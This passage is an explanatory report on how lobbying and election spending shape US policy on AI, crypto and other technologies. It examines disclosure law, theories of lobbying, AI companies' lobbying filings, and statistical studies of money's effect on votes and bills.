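# What lobbying and advocacy spending has bought in emerging-technology policy

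## How money reaches lawmakers, and why its effect is hard to measure

Since 2023, companies and advocacy groups have spent heavily to shape laws on artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency, personal data and biotechnology. Some of the money pays for lobbying, which covers both contacting lawmakers or officials to influence policy and the work that supports those contacts. Some is election spending, which helps elect or defeat candidates. The rest goes to nonprofits, publicity campaigns and hiring people who used to work in government. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) explains that most research concerns the United States because its disclosure rules produce the best data. Those records show much of what groups spent, but not what would have happened to the same bills without the spending.

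### The routes

US law sets no general limit on lobbying spending. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires registration and regular reports, and it applies to charities and unions as well as companies, according to AFJ's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), a guide for nonprofits. The main record is the quarterly lobbying report, in which a lobbying firm or employer lists its total spending, issues, bills and lobbyists. The report names the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted, but not the individual legislators.

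A firm can lobby for a client without having to register, because the legal definition of a lobbyist has gaps. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one contact with officials for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. In one of its examples, a lawyer spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while a colleague spends 25% of his but speaks to none. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so their firm need not register for that client, even if its fees exceed the usual threshold of $3,500 a quarter.

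Election spending has had few limits since 2010. The Congressional Research Service (2023) traces the change to two court rulings. *Citizens United* let corporations and unions spend independently for or against candidates, and *SpeechNow* let donors give without limit to groups that do so. The rulings led to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court also removed the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). Limits on gifts to parties remain, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*.

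Nonprofits offer donors more privacy. A "social welfare" organization, or 501(c)(4) in the tax code, may spend on elections as long as this is not the majority of its activity, and it does not have to name its donors. A nonprofit that spends on politics this way is called a dark money group. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings will then name the nonprofit but not its donors. Charities and most think tanks are 501(c)(3)s. They may not spend on elections, but they may publish research and do some lobbying, and they too can usually keep donors' names private. A company can therefore support its position by giving to organizations that look independent of it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studies corporate philanthropy as a form of advocacy.

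Paid grassroots campaigns, which spend money to get voters to write or call lawmakers, fall outside the federal definition of lobbying, but some states regulate them. New York and California can require reports once a campaign spends more than $5,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*. Federal reports also largely miss social media influencers, polling and the private strategic advice of former lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026).

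Former officials may also lobby openly, usually after a waiting period. The congressional guidance gives the example of a chief of staff who waits one year before calling the member she used to work for. Her new employer must then disclose any such government post she held in the previous 20 years. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual check by Congress's auditors, estimated that about 22% of lobbying reports may not have disclosed these posts properly.

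### Votes, information or help

The oldest suspicion is that groups buy legislators' votes by giving to their campaigns. Nobody can enforce such a deal if the legislator takes the money and votes the other way, so theorists who believe in it usually assume that both sides expect to deal again. Hall and Deardorff (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* and found it mixed at best. In one of the more careful studies they discuss, farm groups appeared to win votes on two farm bills by giving an extra $180 in 1985 and an extra $130 in 1990. Hall and Deardorff remarked that at that price, legislators were practically giving their votes away. Groups also gave most to legislators who already agreed with them, which is hard to explain if they were trying to buy votes.

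This evidence is weaker for the present than it looks, because it comes from ordinary political action committees, which give capped sums directly to candidates and whose typical gift was under $1,000. A super PAC can spend millions of dollars for or against a candidate in a single race. Studies of small contributions provide little evidence of what a legislator might do to attract that kind of spending or avoid becoming its target.

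A different account treats lobbying as persuasion. The lobbyist knows something that the legislator does not, perhaps how a rule would work in practice or how voters at home would react to it. de Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, define lobbying as the private transfer of information, and argue that politicians most want to know how taking a position will affect their re-election, their promotion and the policies they care about. Since the lobbyist has a reason to distort the truth, the legislator must also judge how much to believe. This account implies that lobbyists should focus on undecided legislators, but Hall and Deardorff cite several surveys in which lobbyists spent most of their time with allies.

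"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them do more, without changing their opinions. Legislators care about many issues and have small staffs, so time spent on one issue leaves less for others. Lobbyists add to what an office can do by supplying research, drafting and a count of likely votes.

In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbying group's issue and everything else. How much a lobbyist's help increases the effort spent on the group's issue depends on the form of the help. If the lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, the office saves some hours and may spend most of them on other things. If the lobbyist instead brings a good idea for an amendment, the office has to assign its own staff to develop it, which shifts effort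 toward the group's issue. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, which recipients get only if they also contribute. It follows that lobbyists should work most with their strongest allies, and especially with committee chairs and party leaders, whose effort has more effect.

The subsidy account fits the surveys better than vote-buying does, though not perfectly. By 2013 de Figueiredo and Richter saw growing agreement that groups lobby both their allies and legislators near the middle, and leave only firm opponents alone. Hall and Deardorff offered their theory as an addition to the other two theories, which may well hold in some cases. If they are even partly right, research that compares donations with recorded votes will miss much of lobbying's effect. Lobbying could change a law without changing any votes, by giving an ally time to write an amendment.

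### What a group can get for its money

The most visible outcome for a bill is passage, but its opponents want it defeated or, failing that, delayed. A company that profits under the existing rules may find a delay of several years nearly as valuable as a defeat.

Other groups will accept a law if its wording changes. A company might drop its opposition to a privacy bill once the sponsors remove a private right of action, which lets individuals, not only officials, sue over violations. It might even campaign for the bill if it includes preemption, meaning the federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies can therefore win when a bill that regulates them passes, so counting the bills passed and blocked would misclassify some outcomes.

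Lobbying continues after a law passes. Hall and Miler (2008) applied the idea of lobbying as a subsidy to the oversight of government agencies. Challenging an agency takes work, and individual legislators have little capacity or incentive to do it, so lobbyists do some of it for sympathetic legislators. This can weaken enforcement even when the law itself doesn't change.

Finally, an issue may never come up, which leaves researchers no bill or vote to count. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that firms often lobby to keep things as they are, and that what they obtain this way is not visible in the law. This makes successful blocking hard to document and equally hard to rule out.

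### Why blocking is easier

A bill in Congress ordinarily has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber. The two chambers must then agree on one text, and the president must sign it. Supporters have to win at every stage, so opponents can stop a bill by winning at just one. If a hypothetical bill faces five stages and has an independent 80% chance at each, it becomes law about 33% of the time. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that chance only to 41%, while opponents who block the bill at one stage reduce it to zero.

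The Senate adds the filibuster, which blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a measure that the majority supports. Opponents can filibuster most bills at least twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Often a threat is enough, because the majority leader may decide not to spend floor time on the bill, or its sponsors may accept changes they dislike to avoid a filibuster. An interest group with a few dozen friendly senators can therefore get a bill delayed or reworded without a vote.

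Nominations and budget bills passed under a procedure called reconciliation are exceptions to the 60-vote rule and need only a simple majority. A simple majority could also change the rule itself. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, four short of 60, and *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a party divided over whether to change the rule. Even without the filibuster, most Democratic bills would face President Trump's veto until January 2029, as *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) notes.

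The difficulty of passing a bill doesn't inherently favor industry. A company that wants Congress to override state laws needs a bill to pass, so its opponents have the advantage. One way around the obstacles is for members to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to enact each year, such as the defense authorization. When a bill is blocked, that doesn't prove its opponents' money worked, because most bills would have failed anyway. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues before Congress, in a study that de Figueiredo and Richter summarize, and found that policy usually stays the same but tends to change substantially when it does change.

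### The selection problem

In another invented example, a group spends $10 million on a bill with a 20% chance of passing and raises that chance to 35%. It also spends $1 million on a bill that already had a 90% chance, and this money changes nothing. In a hundred such pairs, about 35 of the bills that got $10 million would pass, and about 90 of those that got $1 million. Anyone who compared spending with passage would conclude that money hurts a bill's chances, even though the $10 million raised them by 15 percentage points.

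Groups choose where to spend, so the bills and races they pick differ from the rest before any money arrives. This is called the selection problem. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing the same bill with and without it, but researchers can observe only one of the two.

A simple comparison can also overstate the effect of lobbying if, as De Figueiredo and Richter argue, groups are more likely to lobby when they expect to succeed. They note that only about 10% of publicly traded firms lobby on their own behalf. If the other 90% stay out because they expect no return, the results of those that lobby are a poor guide to what the others would gain. Election spending is hard to assess for the same reason. A super PAC that backs favorites in safe seats will have an excellent record but may not have changed any result. Its record is more informative in races that independent raters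 judged competitive before the vote, though it can pick the stronger candidates there too.

More data does not necessarily help, because lobbying changes little from year to year. A firm that lobbies one year has a 92% chance of lobbying the next. De Figueiredo and Richter imagine a group that spends $100,000 every year and wins a $1 million government contract every year. Since neither figure changes, nobody can tell whether one causes the other. Researchers also fail to observe some factors and leave out others. For example, a company may get its way because it employs people in an important legislator's district, but its lobbyists may get the credit.

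Spending by opponents also makes the effect hard to measure. If two coalitions spend equally and cancel each other out, spending may appear to have no effect, even though either coalition would lose if it stopped. The more convincing studies use an outside event that changes a group's access or costs for reasons unrelated to the bill, such as the retirement of a senator whose former aides now work as lobbyists. Such events are rare and seldom coincide with the bills people most want to know about.

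### Whether new technology changes the odds

Money arguably has more influence on technical subjects, because few legislators can say unaided which AI systems are dangerous or how the law should classify a crypto token. Hall and Deardorff assume that lobbyists know more about their issue than legislators do, and quote a senator who said that lobbyists could teach him in half an hour what would take hours of reading. In a new field, that gap is presumably wider, which makes lobbyists' help more useful and makes it harder for legislators to notice when a lobbyist slants the facts. New issues also tend to begin with low salience, meaning that few voters notice or care about them, so legislators are freer to take a lobbyist's advice.

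On the other hand, lobbyists have fewer clear allies on a new technology than on taxes or guns. Many legislators have no settled position, and a group that helps them cannot be sure what they will do with the help. Hall and Deardorff therefore predict that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted legislators. The persuasion account implies the opposite, because legislators without a view are the ones most worth trying to persuade. If the subsidy account is right, lobbying money should achieve little on a new issue until alliances form, and election spending might matter first because it can put allies in office. Early lobbying money should matter most if the persuasion account is the better description.

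The answer also matters for safety advocates, the groups pressing for binding safeguards on advanced AI. AI companies fund some of these groups. Vote-buying favors whoever has the most to spend, but under the subsidy account a group with no campaign money can still get access because like-minded legislators want its research. Hall and Deardorff cite evidence that public interest groups have an advantage here, since their reports tend to get better press than those of companies with a financial stake. That advantage depends on a reputation for independence, which is harder to keep when some of a group's funding comes from an AI company.

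## What lobbying disclosures show

Most news stories about how much a technology company spends in Washington rely on its lobbying reports. These reports are good evidence of which issues the company works on and when its interest in them grew, but poor evidence of what it got for its money, because the company gives only one spending total each quarter and does not have to disclose what it asked for.

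### One report, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. It names the registrant, which does the lobbying, and the client, which the registrant lobbies for. OpenAI was reporting on its own staff, so it entered its operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as both. An outside lobbying firm enters the fees it received from the client, while a company with its own lobbyists enters its estimated spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. OpenAI entered $890,000, which should include any payments to outside lobbying firms as well as its own staff costs.

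A company must also choose one of three accounting methods. Method A uses the disclosure law's definition of lobbying. Methods B and C use definitions from the tax code, which also cover work on state legislation and appeals to the general public. Two companies that do the same work can therefore report different totals.

The rest of the report is organized by issue. OpenAI chose three codes from a standard list: computer industry, copyright, and science and technology. Under each code, a company describes its specific issues in its own words. OpenAI's descriptions were very short. Its whole entry under computer industry is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright." It named no bill. It reported lobbying the House and Senate under all three codes, the White House under two, and the Commerce and Labor departments under science and technology alone.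 It named four lobbyists, two of whom worked on copyright. The remaining lines are for foreign interests, affiliated organizations, changes of staff and any lobbyist's conviction for crimes such as bribery.

OpenAI's report leaves the column for lobbyists' former government jobs empty, although all four of its lobbyists had worked in Congress. According to Legis1, one was general counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee and another was deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham. Companies normally list these jobs only when a lobbyist first appears on a report, so the blanks do not mean that OpenAI broke the rules. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) marked three of its seven lobbyists as new and listed their past posts. One had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate, and another had left a House member's office that January. The next quarter's report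 names the same three people without their past posts, so readers have to check the earlier report to find them.

Anthropic describes the issues it lobbies on at greater length than OpenAI does. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists twelve numbered bills, along with the annual defense authorization and the federal budget, but doesn't give the company's position on any of them. The entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act is "matters related to export controls and distillation" (distillation means training one AI model on another's output). Nvidia, which makes AI chips, also lobbied on export controls in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A reader would need other sources to learn whether the two companies wanted the same thing.

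No one can work out what Anthropic spent on each bill, because it reported only one total for the quarter. Counting how often each bill appears would not help, because Anthropic entered the same list of bills under both computer industry and science and technology. The form also doesn't record whether the lobbyists changed anyone's mind.

### The totals since 2023

OpenAI started lobbying the federal government in late 2023 and reported spending $260,000 that year. Its quarterly figures, compiled by Ithildin, add up to $1.76 million for 2024. Its 2025 total was $2.99 million, including $890,000 in the last quarter. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic had spent $3.1 million in all of 2025.

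The table compares six companies in two recent quarters. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), except OpenAI's, which is from Legis1. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Federal lobbying, $ million | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
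|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | over 1.0 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.20 |

Meta still spends far more than the AI start-ups. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose more than fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Stan reported that seven of the largest technology companies spent a combined $21.25 million in that second quarter, almost exactly what they spent in the first. Lobbyists and political experts told the Financial Times that AI companies face more political fights and are building a more permanent presence in Washington.

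### Why published totals disagree

In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 22% from the second quarter and nearly 60% from a year earlier. The Albanian news site 24 Orë gave a total of nearly $6 million for the same three companies in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026).

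The most likely reason for the gap is that POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported. Its third-quarter figure of $7.5 million, a 22% rise, implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own totals for that quarter, in the table above, add up to $4.4 million. Outside firms file their own reports, and a company's total should already include what it paid them, so adding the two counts the same money twice. Ithildin did this when it put OpenAI's lobbying from 2023 to 2025 at $6.95 million. OpenAI's own reports total $5.01 million, and the rest is what three outside firms reported. POGO's growth rates may still be about right if it counted the same way each time.

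Totals also depend on which organizations a researcher includes. Issue One, a political reform group, counted $71 million for eight large firms in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the technology industry. For the first quarter of 2026, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $20 million for 11 companies and their trade associations. Fortune (2026) attributed the same $20 million to the 11 companies alone.

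Lobbying reports also do not include positions, so they cannot be used to divide an industry's total into money spent for and against a rule. The head of Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," but POGO noted that some of the companies favor more oversight.

### Why companies spend so little

Even the largest of these sums is tiny for the company that pays it. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion (Gerut 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Its $5.9 million of federal lobbying was about one dollar in every 11,000 of that revenue.

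AI is also a small part of the lobbying business. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles the filings, put total federal lobbying spending in 2024 at about $4.4 billion, so AI's share was roughly 3%.

Federal policy can be worth billions of dollars to a company, so if a few million could reliably change it, companies should keep spending more until the extra money stopped paying off. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) examined why they don't in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* and concluded that campaign contributions buy little policy. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave for much the same reasons that they take part in politics in other ways. Because politicians could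 raise money from so many people, no single interest group had much influence over them. This argument is about contributions, so it applies to lobbying only by analogy, and it predates super PACs.

Lobbying could also have a high average return and still not be worth increasing. A company's first few lobbyists can reach its strongest allies in Congress and the chairs of the committees that matter most to it, so later hires add less. Meta had 86 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, by Issue One's count, or about one for every six members of Congress. Another 86 would probably add little, because members and their staff have limited time to meet them. This explanation fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help for busy allies.

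Companies may also limit their lobbying because others share the benefits. If Congress overrode state AI laws, every AI developer would gain, including those that had spent nothing on lobbying for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. This can't be the whole explanation, because many fights concern only one company, which has to pay for its own lobbying, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

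Lobbying reports also cover only part of what the industry spends on politics. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Counting this money reduces the puzzle but doesn't resolve it, because the amount is still small compared with the revenue at stake.

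A company may find lobbying worthwhile even if it has very little effect. Suppose a rule would be worth $1 billion to a company, and $6 million of lobbying raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point. The expected gain is $10 million, which is more than the lobbying costs. No researcher could detect a one-point change from the outcome of a single bill. Lobbying spending therefore shows that companies expect some effect, but that effect could be too small to see.

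### How many organizations lobby on AI

OpenSecrets counted 458 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted individual lobbyists and found that more than 3,500 worked on AI issues in 2025, or 25% of all federal lobbyists. According to Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), they worked overwhelmingly for corporate interests.

The 25% figure overstates how much of the lobbyists' work was about AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted any lobbyist whose disclosures mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers or a few related terms even once. About 90% of the matches were for artificial intelligence, so the other terms made little difference. But a hospital's lobbyist who raised AI in one meeting and Medicare payments in fifty would count the same as someone who works full time for OpenAI.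 This helps explain how AI can involve a quarter of lobbyists but bring in only around 3% of the money. Another reason may be that Bloomberg Government's $130 million appears to cover only outside firms' fees, not what companies pay their own staff.

The counts still show that AI has become a routine subject for lobbyists from many industries. That makes it harder to say what "the AI industry" wants from Congress, because many of the organizations involved buy AI systems, compete with them or worry about being replaced by them.

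### What the reports leave out

Some people who influence policy never appear on a lobbying report. They include part-time lobbyists and strategists whom the legal definition excludes, and usually chief executives. Bloomberg Government described visits to the White House as part of how technology companies got what they wanted from the Trump administration in 2025. A chief executive can make several such visits without approaching the definition's threshold of 20% of their time.

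Trade associations let companies lobby together, and a company that would rather not oppose a popular bill in its own name can leave that to its association. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios. Its members include competing companies with different priorities, and the total doesn't show how much each member paid or which members wanted it to lobby on a particular bill.

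Federal reports also reveal little about state lobbying. A company that lobbies against an AI bill in California reports that work to California, under state rules and on a different form. This is a serious gap for AI policy, because states have passed many of the rules that companies most want to change. The accounting methods make the gap worse, because a federal total under method B or C can include some state lobbying without showing how much, while one under method A leaves it out.

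Lobbying money can also be reported under a name that few readers would think to search for. Alphabet reports its lobbying through subsidiaries such as Google, according to JBizNews' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. Axios (2025) noted that OpenAI's nonprofit arm reported $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025, separately from the $620,000 that its for-profit company spent. Backers could also set up a new company or coalition to be the client. The form has lines for affiliated organizations, but a reader must first find the new client's report, and its backers might not be listed there.

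Lobbying disclosures can help identify lobbyists shared by several companies. Issue One counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in early 2026, including 30 at outside firms that represented at least two of the six. When one of those 30 meets a senator, each client's report may list the Senate, but the reports won't show which client's business they discussed.

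### What the timing of lobbying shows

The reports are most useful for following one company from quarter to quarter. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed how the military could use Anthropic's AI, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's first-quarter report lists defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among its issues. Within days of the designation, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to the Trump administration, according to a Bloomberg story summarized in Ben's Bites' *Filing*.

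In another dispute, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which led the company to take its models offline, according to Axios. Anthropic had listed contacts with only Congress and the White House in its first-quarter report, but added the Commerce and Treasury departments in its second. This looks like a response to the controls, although the report doesn't date the contacts, and some may have come before June.

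Anthropic also spent a record amount that quarter, probably because it was in trouble. This is an example of the selection problem. The spending might have shortened the dispute or made no difference, and Anthropic's reports would look the same either way.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, spent a record $10.4 million on lobbying in 2024, the year Congress passed a law requiring it to sell TikTok's US business or have the app banned. It spent another $8.3 million in 2025, and the US and China then approved a sale to a group of investors. The lobbying failed to stop the law, but it may have won ByteDance time or better terms. Nvidia, by contrast, was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants, Axios reported in July 2025. Its chips were central to the government's AI plans, which may have helped it more than its lobbying did.

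## Statistical studies of money, votes and bills

Lobbying reports record spending but not results, so researchers have to measure influence by comparing the spending with outcomes such as legislators' votes, the fate of bills or companies' tax savings. Their estimates range from almost no effect to a return of 22,000%, in large part because the studies counted different things.

### Crypto money and House Democrats

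In July 2025, 102 House Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value), and 78 voted for the Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether money from crypto interests helps explain which Democrats voted yes.

The paper uses logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a yes vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) while holding the other factors constant. The model covers 212 Democrats and has five factors: crypto money, the percentage of Hispanic residents in the district, the percentage of households with incomes over $200,000, and two ideology scores based on members' voting records. The paper also tests members' ages and victory margins, the presidential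 vote in each district, and differences between states, but none of these helped explain the votes. Its text and table give slightly different figures for the income and Hispanic factors but the same figure for crypto money.

The money includes gifts to a member's committees and super PAC spending on ads supporting the member, minus any spending on ads against the member, from the 2022 election cycle through July 2025. About two-thirds of it was for super PAC advertising.

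Each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. For $100,000, that compounds to about 22% higher odds (1.002^100 ≈ 1.22). A Democrat with a 50% chance of voting yes has odds of 1 to 1, and odds of 1.22 to 1 correspond to a chance of about 55%. The table applies the same calculation to other sums and starting probabilities.

| Chance of a yes vote without the money | With $10,000 | With $100,000 | With $1 million |
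|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 11.9% | 45.0% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 91.7% | 98.5% |

More than half of House Democrats received less than $10,000, and about a fifth received nothing. The model implies that crypto money made almost no difference for them. It could have mattered for the fifth, about 40 members, who received $100,000 or more. Even for them, ideology mattered a lot. By the model's estimates, $100,000 had about the same weight as a shift of 0.02 to the right on an ideology scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1.

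These figures are approximate because the published coefficient of 0.002 is rounded. The unrounded estimate could put the Democrat who started at 50% anywhere from about 54% to 56%. For the Clarity Act, the estimate was half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The result is also only an association, because of the same selection problem. Crypto donors had good reason to support Democrats who already liked crypto, and those Democrats would have voted yes without the money. If a super PAC helped a pro-crypto candidate win in 2024, the regression would link its money to her yes vote in 2025 even though nobody had changed her mind. The money might still have mattered by putting her in Congress, but that is different from influencing how she voted once there.

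Committee seats may also confound the results. Members who oversee finance probably attract more crypto money and hear more from the industry, and the final model does not account for committee membership. The House voted on July 17, but the money data run to the end of the month, so a few late gifts may have been thanks for a vote. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge in a note that factors they did not examine may have affected the votes.

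### Democrats who turned against Dodd-Frank

An earlier study, *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2020), made a better comparison by looking at Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis. Between October 2013 and January 2015, the House voted on five bills that would weaken the act or regulation more generally. Since these Democrats had once supported the act and still represented much the same districts, their basic views and backgrounds could not easily explain why some later sided with the banks.

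On one bill 36 of 120 Democrats broke with their party, and on two others only three did. Each $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9% higher odds of breaking ranks. In December 2014, when the House voted to loosen rules on banks' trading in derivatives, about 26% of these Democrats sided with the banks. For a member with that average chance, another $100,000 would raise it to about 28%. Given the study's standard error, the increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3% to 26%.

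Some Democrats received several times that amount. Democrats who sided with the banks in December 2014 had received an average of $335,500 from finance, compared with $116,900 for those who did not. Members leaving Congress had nearly three times the odds of breaking with their party. Ferguson and colleagues suspected that some of them wanted to impress future employers, but the votes alone can't show this, because retiring members also no longer had to worry about primary voters.

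Ferguson and colleagues describe each legislator as their own control, which strictly would mean testing only whether the same person sided with the banks more often after receiving more money. But their model also compares Democrats who received a lot with Democrats who received little, so lasting differences between the two groups can still affect the result. For the June 2014 vote, they also counted contributions from the whole 2013–14 election cycle, including money that arrived after the vote.

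The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on political spending, said a 2017 version of the study exaggerated the scale of political spending and overestimated its effect. Ferguson and colleagues argued that other research misses much of the money. One well-known dataset showed about $50 million from finance and real estate for the 2007–08 House elections. When they traced individual donors more carefully, they found over $90 million. Random errors in measuring money usually make its effect look smaller, so some older findings of no effect may reflect poor data.

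### What happens to whole bills

Money can change some votes without changing whether a bill passes. If a group gave $100,000 to each of 40 Democrats who were evenly split on the GENIUS Act, and the association between donations and votes were entirely causal, the group would gain about two votes for $4 million, which is seldom enough to decide a bill in the House.

Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, studied bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin because those states require groups to report which bills they lobby on and what position they take, which federal lobbying reports do not show. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when groups lobbied against them, but it did not win votes on the committees that handled the bills. It was most strongly linked to which bills reached the agenda.

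This fits Hall and Deardorff's account, in which lobbyists mostly help allies do more. An ally who chairs a committee can leave a bill off the schedule without any other legislator having to change a vote.

Opposition and failure could be linked even if opponents had no influence, since a badly designed bill will attract opponents and would probably fail anyway. But selection may also work in the other direction, because opponents have little need to fight a bill that is unlikely to pass. The bills they do fight should therefore start with better chances than most, and if those bills still fail more often, the simple comparison may understate the opponents' effect. Butler and Miller also worked from groups' positions, so their results are better evidence that lobbying matters than of what an extra dollar buys.

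A statistical analysis in *Nature Climate Change* found a similar pattern in lobbying on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a federal climate bill that passed the House in 2009 but never became law. According to Big Think's summary, *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose money under the bill.

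Lobbying budgets mattered less in the broadest federal study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues. They chose 98 issues at random, followed them from 1999 to 2002, and interviewed the main lobbyists on each. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, campaign contributions, lobbying spending and the other measures of financial strength they tested had little relation to outcomes, for single groups or whole coalitions. Better-funded groups did have a modest advantage when defending existing policy.

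Most of the 98 issues had lobbyists on both sides, and a typical coalition included both rich and poor groups. A drug company might be allied with a patients' charity and opposed by an equally wealthy insurer. This makes total budgets a poor predictor of who will win, even if every member of a coalition needs its lobbyists.

Whether the study's 40% success rate is high is a matter of judgment. A group's success rate does not measure the effect of its lobbying, because an election, a crisis or a new president can help it get the change it wanted. An essay for the Progressive Policy Institute cited the 40% rate as evidence that lobbying works well, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington.

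The random sample is a great strength of this study because it includes obscure issues that journalists and most researchers ignore. But the study takes existing law as its starting point. Wealthy groups may have shaped that law decades earlier and now need only to defend it. If so, money could have a strong influence on policy as a whole despite its weak link to policy *change*.

### How a small effect can pay

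Counting bills can also miss lobbying victories, because one proposal may appear in several bills, fail in most of them and become law in another. In 2008, a solar tax credit failed in an energy bill but passed as part of the financial industry bailout. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang therefore split 445 bills from the 2007–2008 Congress into 538 separate policies and traced each one. Only five of the bills (1.1%) became law, but 45 of the policies (8.4%) did.

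Kang's raw figures show why spending and success are hard to connect:

| Who lobbied on the policy | Share that became law |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| Opponents only | 4.4% |
| Supporters only | 8.4% |
| Both sides | 13.8% |

Opposition did not make these policies more likely to pass. Groups on both sides simply paid more attention to proposals with a real chance.

To separate the effect of lobbying from these choices, Kang built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy) decide how much to spend on each policy while anticipating what the others will do. Lobbying reports don't break spending down by policy, so Kang inferred it by assuming that each coalition keeps spending until another dollar would return less than a dollar in expected benefit.

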